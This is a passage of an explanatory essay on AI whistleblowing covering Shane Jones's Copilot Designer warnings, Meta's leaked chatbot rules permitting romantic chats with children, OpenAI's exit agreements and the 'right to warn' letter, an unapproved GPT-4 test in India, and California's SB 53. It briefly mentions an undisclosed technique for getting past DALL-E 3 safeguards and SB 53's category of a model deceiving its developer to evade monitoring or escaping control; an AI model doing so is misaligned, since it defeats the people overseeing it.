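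Microsoft never withdrew the product. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that the FTC confirmed receiving Jones's letter but declined to say more. *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, an organization that helps AI whistleblowers, found no public information on whether the FTC or the board had acted on his requests. It also reports that Jones still works at Microsoft and that OpenAI met with him and later thanked him publicly for finding a different flaw.

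Jones told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection if he needed it. It is not obvious which law would have protected him. Sarbanes-Oxley applies to Microsoft, a listed company, but Jones's letters don't allege fraud. He objected that Microsoft was not warning consumers, but he did not accuse it of breaking any particular law. Microsoft's restraint, and perhaps the publicity, may have done more than any statute to protect his job.

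### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The document that Reuters obtained in 2025, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, a chatbot could hold a romantic or sensual conversation with a child and praise the child's looks, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other passages allowed chatbots to write arguments that demeaned people by race, and false stories about public figures as long as a disclaimer marked them as untrue.

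Reuters did not identify its source, who may or may not have been an employee. But readers did not have to trust the source, because Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions earlier that month, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said such conversations should never have been allowed and called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies".

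That explanation is hard to reconcile with the document, which listed Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, as having approved the rules. The reviewers may have missed a few lines in a very long text, or they may have read them and agreed, but nobody outside Meta could tell which from the passages alone. Stone also said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. The company declined to share the new version, so the public had only Meta's word for what the new rules were.

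The rules do not show how often a chatbot behaved this way. They set an outer limit on outputs and, according to the document, did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable ones. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. Without the document, Meta could have described each of those conversations as a failure to enforce its rules, but the document showed that some of them may have complied.

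The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found it understandable that Meta had kept the document confidential, but he was frustrated because such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.

### How officials responded to the Meta document

Officials reacted to the Meta document much faster than they had to Jones:

- On August 15, the day after the report, Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Meta preserve its records and hand over documents so that Congress could investigate (Hawley, 2025).
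- On August 25, 44 state attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies about sexual conversations with children, as the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) announced. They cited both reported conversations and the leaked rules, according to 404 Media.
- Senator Ed Markey quoted the rules in a letter to Meta. Markey urged the company, not for the first time, to keep minors off its chatbots altogether.
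- On September 11, the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions and how they limit children's use of them. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, notes that the FTC can use such orders for broad studies without pursuing a specific enforcement action.

Besides editing the document, Meta updated its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm, according to The Decoder (2025). Particle's *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters* reports that in early 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built parental controls, but still let teenagers use its general assistant.

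More internal documents became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit against Meta. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had filed it in December 2023, before the leak, mainly over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The documents indicated that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. Stone called the state's account inaccurate and selective, as IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports.

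In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties. On August 6 a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million. According to PPC Land, the order also requires Meta to bar users under 18 in New Mexico from romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. Meta's obligations last five years, but that period is paused during an appeal if the company posts a bond. Meta has said it will appeal. PBS notes that the company has no deadline for introducing the safeguards.

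Later that month Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with the attorneys general of other states and territories. Torrez welcomed the settlement but told Gioino that it lacked the chatbot ban New Mexico had won (*Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026).

Both cases were mostly about the design of social media, and New Mexico had obtained internal evidence of its own, so these sums should not be credited to the leak. The leak's clearest effects were the deleted passages, the attorneys general's letter and the demands from senators. Attorneys general may well put more pressure on chatbot developers, as Whitford and Miller (2026) expect in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*.

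### Reproducibility as a safeguard

A disclosure is reproducible if someone else can follow the same steps and get the same kind of result. In both cases, outsiders could reproduce the claims about what the product did, but not the claims about what the company knew or had decided.

| Claim | How an outsider could check it | Confidential information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Designer returned harmful pictures to simple prompts | Try the prompts | None |
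| Jones's technique got past DALL-E 3's safeguards | Try the technique, which he kept private | None from Microsoft, but details that could help abusers |
| Microsoft handled his reports badly | See the messages and records | Internal messages and procedures |
| Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers | Talk to them from a teenager's account | None |
| Meta's staff had approved such conversations | See the rules and have Meta confirm them | The rules themselves |

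When outsiders can reproduce a harmful output, the public doesn't have to take the word of an insider who may be mistaken. CNBC reproduced the kinds of pictures Jones described. An editor at Tom's Hardware also got offensive pictures, including antisemitic caricatures, and had published similar findings in January, two months before Jones wrote to the FTC. If Jones had been exaggerating, reporters could have found out quickly. An employer also has a weaker claim to confidentiality when any customer can produce the same output.

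Because outputs vary from run to run, however, a short test can easily miss a real problem. If a prompt returns a harmful picture with probability *p* and each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a prompt produces a harmful picture 1 percent of the time, a reporter who tries it 50 times has only about a 40 percent chance of seeing one, and is more likely to conclude, wrongly, that there is no problem. Fifty clean pictures are strong evidence only against rates above roughly 6 percent. Yet at a rate of 1 percent, a million requests would produce about 10,000 harmful pictures.

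Jones sent the board more than 200 troubling pictures, which proved that the tool could make them. But his letters do not give the total number of pictures he generated, so nobody could work out how common the troubling ones were. A count of attempts and failures for each prompt would have made his case much stronger, and he could have provided it without revealing anything confidential.

Whether other people can reproduce a discloser's results also depends on which product they test, and when. Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT used the same DALL-E 3 model but would not give users the same harmful pictures, because OpenAI's safeguards were different. Someone who tried his prompts in ChatGPT could have wrongly concluded that he had invented his results. (His statement also raises a question about his December letter, which asked OpenAI to suspend the model in its own products as well as in the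 service it offers to outside developers.) People who tried the blocked prompts in Copilot Designer after March 8 would also have failed to reproduce the pictures. A discloser therefore needs to record the product, the date and the exact prompt, and ideally to have someone independent repeat the test before the company learns of it.

Outsiders can test chatbots in much the same way. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. A regulator or a parents' group could do the same to Meta's chatbots. But however many conversations they ran, they couldn't tell whether a bad reply had broken Meta's rules or followed them. They would need the rules, which they would have to get from an insider, from the company, or through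 a legal demand such as the ones Hawley made and New Mexico's lawyers pursued in court.

### Names, sources and secrets

Jones went public under his own name, which helped people judge his claims. Reporters could ask about his job and methods, and when Microsoft implied that he had skipped the internal channels, he could answer with documents. Being named also exposed him to pressure, as the deleted letter shows. Reuters' source avoided that risk by staying anonymous but could not publicly explain how the passages had got into the rules or whether anyone at Meta had objected to them. The anonymity did little harm to the report's credibility because Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. If Meta had refused to comment, readers would have had to rely on Reuters' reputation, at least until a court or Congress obtained the original.

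Jones needed almost no confidential information to warn the public about the pictures. OpenAI had disclosed part of the problem in October 2023, when it reported that harmless prompts to DALL-E 3 could occasionally produce suggestive pictures, particularly of women. Jones's inside knowledge was mostly about how Microsoft had treated his warnings. The board and the Senate staff had good reason to want that information, and it contained little that a competitor could use. Microsoft's demand that he delete the December letter is therefore hard to justify as protecting secrets, though a company might reasonably object when an employee publicly attacks a business partner. The legal department never told him why it wanted the letter deleted.

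The source of the Meta story needed confidential material to make the central point. Still, the public could have learned what it most needed to know from just the passages about children and the list of people who approved them. Meta had a better claim to secrecy over much of the remaining 200 pages, because detailed rules for training a chatbot might be useful to competitors, and a precise account of which violent pictures a system will make could help people get around its limits.

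If the source was a Meta employee in California, state law could have protected them for reporting suspected lawbreaking to the state attorney general, but not for leaking to a news agency. Meta deleted the worst passages within two weeks of hearing from Reuters. An official investigation would probably have taken longer, and might have stayed confidential for years. Jones did take his concerns to officials, but he had also shown his pictures to CNBC by the time the channel found that Microsoft was blocking some of the prompts he had complained about.

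## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 "right to warn" letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms within a week. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public, and in July a complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements became public. The dispute at OpenAI was about whether employees could speak at all, whereas Lemoine and Jones had disagreed with their employers about particular products. People who want stronger whistleblower laws for AI still cite the OpenAI dispute.

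### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI, then worth about $80 billion, often paid employees mostly in equity, which vested, or became theirs, on a schedule set in the contract. Employees of Silicon Valley startups generally think of vested equity as money they have already earned, much like last month's salary.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described an exit agreement that forbade former OpenAI employees to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity. A contract normally requires each side to give something of value, but in return for giving up the right to criticize OpenAI, employees only kept equity they already had.

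The following week Vox published leaked documents that show how the company got people to sign:

- A separation letter told employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity.
- In practice they could have much less time. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study it, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another, who asked for two more weeks, heard that not signing "could impact your equity".
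- One former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent documents warning that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers, the company-run share sales.
- The incorporation documents of the holding company for OpenAI's equity gave it "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it fired. They also let it decide who could sell in a tender offer.

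The threat about tender offers was harder to object to than the threat to cancel equity, because the former employee would still own the shares, though they might have no way to sell them for years. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The secrecy of the terms also misled outsiders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned that May, as did Jan Leike, with whom he had led the team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike at first posted only "I resigned", and people speculated for days about the reason before he explained that he thought the company had moved away from a culture of safety. If departing employees would keep quiet whether or not they had criticisms, their silence is no evidence about the company. But outsiders who don't know about the agreement have no reason to discount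 that silence, so they naturally take it as a mildly good sign.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence in the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans). He refused to sign the exit agreement.

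TIME values the equity at stake at approximately $2 million, and Sayidali and colleagues at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote that it was unclear how to value it, but that it was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. These figures are compatible, since shares that can't be freely traded have no exact price. Reports differ more on whether he lost the equity. Piper wrote in May that he had had to surrender it, while Sayidali and colleagues write that he risked it and the company backed down. OpenAI says it never canceled anyone's vested equity, so he probably kept it. But when he made the decision, he had good reason to think he was giving it up.

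His refusal preserved his right to criticize the company, but he still had no right to reveal its secrets because he had agreed to keep them confidential when he was hired.

OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that doesn't help its case much. An employee with $2 million at stake who saw even a 10 percent chance of losing it would give up an expected $200,000 for the right to criticize a former employer. Vox reported that most former employees gave in to the pressure.

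On May 17, after Piper's first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never canceled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources considered this a change of policy. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the paperwork had contained a provision about canceling equity. He apologized, saying that the company had never used it and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision had been there since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

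Vox then found Kwon's signature on a separation letter that contained the threat, and Altman's on the incorporation documents, dated April 10, 2023. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents to suggest that Altman knew of the terms. Altman's signature makes him responsible for them but doesn't quite prove he knew of them, since executives sign long documents they haven't read closely. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction.

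Later that week the company announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. It had not yet promised to let its critics take part in tender offers. Confidentiality agreements stayed in force.

### The complaint to the SEC

By then one or more current or former employees had gone to a whistleblower law firm. Kohn (2024) explains in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that the firm filed a formal complaint with the SEC about the agreements and any misconduct they might have deterred employees from reporting. On July 1 he sent the SEC's chair a follow-up letter, which The Washington Post obtained and reported on July 13.

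The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the rule, published in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, "no person may take any action to impede" someone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This prohibits enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to enforce one, to prevent such contact. The rule exempts certain information that a lawyer has from representing a client.

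Imposing such an agreement is enough to break the rule, so the SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. Fixing the contracts afterward doesn't protect a company from sanctions either. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to change its wording and to contact people who had signed the old version. Kohn's letter cited that precedent to argue that OpenAI's reversal in May did not settle the matter.

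Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

1. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Asking for consent would, of course, tell the company who was about to report it.
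3. Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves violated securities rules.
4. Employees had to waive the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, make the company tell all past and current employees about their right to report, and fine it for each improper agreement.

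Rule 21F-17 would have helped OpenAI's employees less than the attention it received might suggest. It protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, it doesn't help with a danger that the company has been honest about. A company can also largely comply by adding a sentence to its contracts that exempts reports to the government, while still forbidding former employees to criticize it in public. OpenAI's promise in May went further on that point than the rule would have required. The rule's advantage is that a regulator can act before any employee has taken a risk. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under it in the 2024 fiscal year. However, a commentator in the National Law Review has questioned whether the SEC's authority extends to every "person".

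The outcome of the complaint is not publicly clear. An SEC representative told Business Insider (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action*, 2024) that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), five senators asked OpenAI whether it would give up other terms that could penalize public critics, such as exclusion from tender offers. They also pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and policies against retaliation, and asked whether it had them itself. Grassley (2024) asked how many OpenAI employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had granted it. The answer would have been good evidence on the second alleged violation.

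### The letter and its signatories

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on June 4, 2024, after the reversal and before the news of the SEC complaint. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously, as did two of the former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

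The "right to warn" letter's central complaint is that confidentiality agreements prevent employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be ignoring them. Ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

The signatories wrote that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable as long as there is no effective government oversight. If a regulator could inspect models and demand test results, there would be a weaker case for employees going to the public but a stronger one for letting them talk to the regulator, because the regulator could use what they said.

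They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. **No gag on criticism.** The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and it will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested benefits. This is a direct response to OpenAI's exit paperwork, and the second part would cover exclusion from tender offers as well as cancellation.
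2. **An anonymous process.** Current and former employees will have a *verifiably* anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. An employee should be able to check the anonymity instead of having to trust the company's word for it.
3. **Open criticism.** The company will let employees raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with those recipients, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
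4. **No retaliation for disclosure as a last resort.** The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. The second and third would require more of companies, but most of the disclosures they would allow are either private or free of trade secrets. The fourth would require much more, because it covers the public release of confidential information.

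### How the fourth principle would work

In explaining the fourth principle, the signatories left employees free to go public as long as no adequate anonymous process exists. Once one does, they said, employees should use it "initially". That word and the phrase about other processes having failed imply that employees could still go public afterward.

This gives a company a reason to build the channel, since doing so can shorten the period in which employees may go straight to the public. The process has to reach the board, regulators, and an independent organization, so an ordinary hotline that ends in the company's legal department would not be adequate, however well the company ran it.

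The principle leaves open who decides that a process has failed. Suppose an employee reports that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks. The board orders a review and concludes three months later that the safeguards are good enough, but the employee still disagrees. One could say that the process worked, because competent people examined the concern and reached a decision, or that it failed, because the danger is still there. The text fits either reading, and under the second an employee could publish confidential information whenever they lost an argument. A practical version would need a deadline for the company's answer and someone outside the company to judge whether that answer was reasonable.

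The letter also leaves unclear whether an employee could publish trade secrets. The third principle explicitly requires people to protect them, but the fourth says only that they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company that adopted the fourth principle could give up only its own claims against an employee, so a business partner that owned part of the information could still sue.

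### The GPT-4 test in India

The most concrete claim that came with the letter involved one such partner, Microsoft. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, set up in 2021. Microsoft says the two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model above them needed a review before its first release.

In a New York Times article published the same day as the letter, Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that the release was a test in India that bypassed the joint board, and that OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had.

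An outsider could hardly have worked this out from public information. In early 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". It also listed GPT-4 among the models that the safety board had reviewed. Both statements could be true even if GPT-4 had been tested before the board approved it. One hint was a November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum, found by Fortune (2023), in which a user in India said that the company's chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, and the post did not show which model had produced the reply or whether anyone had approved the model.

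Accounts differ on who was responsible. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, call the release a direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures, whereas Madhyamam's account mostly blames Microsoft. OpenAI's directors do not seem to have learned of it through formal channels. The New Yorker reported in April 2026, as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*, that an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later signed the letter, told the magazine that it "just was kind of completely ignored".

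Kokotajlo's disclosure was easy to justify. It revealed little that OpenAI or Microsoft needed to protect, because a competitor gains nothing from learning that a company skipped a review. Although there are no reports that the test caused serious harm, the public had an interest in knowing about it because governments were relying on voluntary safeguards like the joint board. He also worded his claim cautiously, as something some employees believed, and the part that Microsoft denied turned out to be true.

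But that took a while to come out, and in the meantime the denial affected how people judged the letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a newsletter article published the same day, told readers who wanted dramatic allegations to expect disappointment. It noted that Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's only specific complaint. Kokotajlo could not easily rebut the denial without records, and his confidentiality obligations discouraged him from producing any. A regulator with Microsoft's deployment logs and the board's approval dates could have settled the matter.

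### Objections and replies

Platformer also complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their general fears to their companies' decisions. The letter contains no test result, incident or date. Platformer allowed that the signatories' agreements might explain this, and the details of OpenAI's reversal support that explanation. The company had released most former employees from their promises not to criticize it, but not from their promises to keep its information confidential. They could therefore say they had lost trust in OpenAI, but in many cases could not give the evidence. More specific claims followed in July, when, according to Grassley's letter, employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing to meet a launch date for GPT-4o.

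A more serious objection is that public disclosures could reveal security-sensitive work. One employee with poor judgment could publish instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, or details that help a foreign government steal it. The signatories' request to avoid unnecessary disclosure depends on that same employee's judgment. The best reply is to direct these disclosures to a regulator, which can receive technical details without publishing them. Within months, two of the signatories, Saunders and Kokotajlo, accepted a restriction of this kind. They praised SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, for allowing companies to redact sensitive information and for protecting only disclosures to government officials. That protection is much narrower than the fourth principle, although they did not say it should replace that principle.

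OpenAI's firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking, shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from a warning. Aschenbrenner says the company had earlier reprimanded him for sharing a memo he wrote about weak security with the board after a major security incident. He also says the document it later called a leak contained nothing sensitive. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. If that is right, the company punished someone who was trying to protect its secrets. But these accounts come from Aschenbrenner and people sympathetic to him, and outsiders cannot check them against the company's records. Saunders told Business Insider that this dismissal and the exit agreements led to the four principles.

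Companies could also object that a right to go public would make employees less candid internally. Safety work depends on employees writing down worries that are half-formed and often wrong. If any colleague may eventually publish those messages, employees will write less, and managers will show sensitive results to fewer people. Safety researchers might lose access first, because they are the most likely to be alarmed. Employees could then know less about the risks than they did before the company granted the right.

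I think this is the best argument against the fourth principle, but it is much weaker against the second. A confidential report to a director or regulator does not make anyone's messages public. Secrecy also damages candor, since employees who expect to lose their savings for criticizing the company after they leave may well be careful about criticizing it while they are there. And OpenAI's restrictive agreements did not stop someone from leaking hundreds of pages of documents to Vox.

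The letter also doesn't define "risk-related concerns". Its list of risks runs from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction, so the phrase could cover almost any decision about a product. The broad wording does little harm in the first principle, which lets people express opinions. A former employee who criticizes a chatbot's effect on inequality reveals no secrets, and the company faces only some bad publicity. But the fourth principle uses the same phrase to set when someone may publish confidential material. A narrower standard would work better there, such as the "substantial and specific danger" in New York's whistleblower law.

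### What companies have adopted since

*AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators by Ganz and Koch (2026), offers a useful standard for comparing companies' reporting channels. It recommends an anonymous and confidential process that is independent of executives and the legal team, and ideally controlled by the board. The person who made the report should get monthly updates, which would have helped Jones, who did not even get a tracking number at Microsoft. The guide also recommends that directors see the reports every quarter and, ideally, that employees be able to report to the board directly.

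OpenAI meets part of this standard. Besides its anonymous line, it has had a published policy on raising concerns since October 2024. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also announced that a safety committee of OpenAI's board would become independent and have the authority to delay a model's release. This committee would be an obvious recipient for a serious warning. The announcement describes briefings from the company's leadership and regular contact with its safety and security teams, but it doesn't describe a way for an individual employee to reach the committee without going through managers. The India episode suggests that such a route matters, since Altman's briefings to the board had left out something that at least one employee thought a director should know.

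Anthropic went further on non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements had contained them, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In October it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that any future non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. Letting people reveal the clause addresses the secrecy that had made OpenAI's agreements so effective. The policy also let employees anonymously report possible breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, or to the board if the report concerned that executive's conduct. An employee who thought the policy itself was too weak would have had to raise that concern another way.

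Google's general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation and offers a helpline, covers Google DeepMind's employees. The helpline is meant for misconduct of all kinds, from expenses to harassment, so the people who read a report about a dangerous test result might not understand it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a section on oversight and reporting channels.

Outsiders still know fairly little about how these channels work in practice. In July 2026 AIWI, which Koch runs, was still campaigning for AI companies to publish their reporting policies. The number of reports a line receives would not reveal much either, because a year without any could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the line. An anonymous survey would be more informative, particularly if it asked employees whether they knew who read the reports and whether they would use the line to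 complain about a senior executive. Ganz and Koch write that the main deterrent for potential whistleblowers is the belief that nobody will act on their reports.

Independent experts, the third recipient in the letter's second principle, are now somewhat easier to reach. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, employees can anonymously ask questions of experts they help choose, without revealing confidential information. This could help an employee find out whether a worrying result is unusual before accusing anyone. The experts can't confirm that the result is real, because they never see the model or the test records. Third-party evaluators do test models, but the developer may restrict what they can publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of AI companies, included a question about these restrictions. One answer option was that evaluators could publish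 after a model's release without the company's approval.

The promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 cover criticism and internal reports. They do not protect someone who takes confidential information to the press after every other route has failed, as the fourth principle would. The companies can also rewrite these policies, and an employee who suffers retaliation despite them may find them hard to enforce in court.

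## California's SB 53

Companies can change their own reporting policies at any time, but since January 2026 California law has required some of the same things. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's broader 2024 bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

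### Which companies and employees the act covers

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations per second would need about 116 days to do that much computing. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must run an anonymous reporting channel and publish a safety plan, which the act calls a frontier AI framework.

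Outsiders can't always tell which companies qualify, because developers don't always publish how much computing power they use. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies published that same week, also named Google and Anthropic among the developers subject to California and European rules.

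The act gives its special protection to "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose there are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorization, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
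- A catastrophic risk, which the act defines separately, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

SB 53 covers only employees whose jobs involve the risk of one of these incidents, though they don't have to witness one. It is unclear how many people that includes. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the few people who assess catastrophic risks. A court may eventually have to decide, and until then many employees can't be sure whether they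 are covered.

### The two grounds for a disclosure

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to

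- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

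The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, and risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion. It is unclear whether a very large financial loss would be enough by itself, because the employee must also believe there is a danger to health or safety.

The violation ground may be more useful in practice, because the act gave developers many new duties. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious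 injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Employees who are not "covered" can also report these violations under California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. This helps the employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, whose company misrepresented the results of a dangerous cyberattack test. If the attacks could exceed the threshold and the model could carry them out without meaningful human oversight, lying about the results now violates state law, so an employee in San Francisco no longer has to argue that the lie defrauded shareholders.

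| | Danger that breaks no law | Breach of SB 53 | Anonymous internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected | Large developers must provide it |
| Other employee in California | Not protected | Protected under section 1102.5 | Company may or may not give access |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | No right to use it |

### Recipients, the internal channel and remedies

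A covered employee can report on either ground to

- the state attorney general,
- a federal authority,
- a person with authority over the employee, or
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The act does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. Employees can still report a *violation* to it, since section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency.

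The final text bars developers from using a policy or contract to prevent these disclosures. An earlier draft mentioned only rules, regulations and policies, and LawAI warned that it probably would not cover an individual nondisclosure agreement. Developers must also notify covered employees of their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticizes the law overall but counts this notice and the internal channel as steps forward.

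The internal channel must let covered employees report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with any of them accused of wrongdoing in it.

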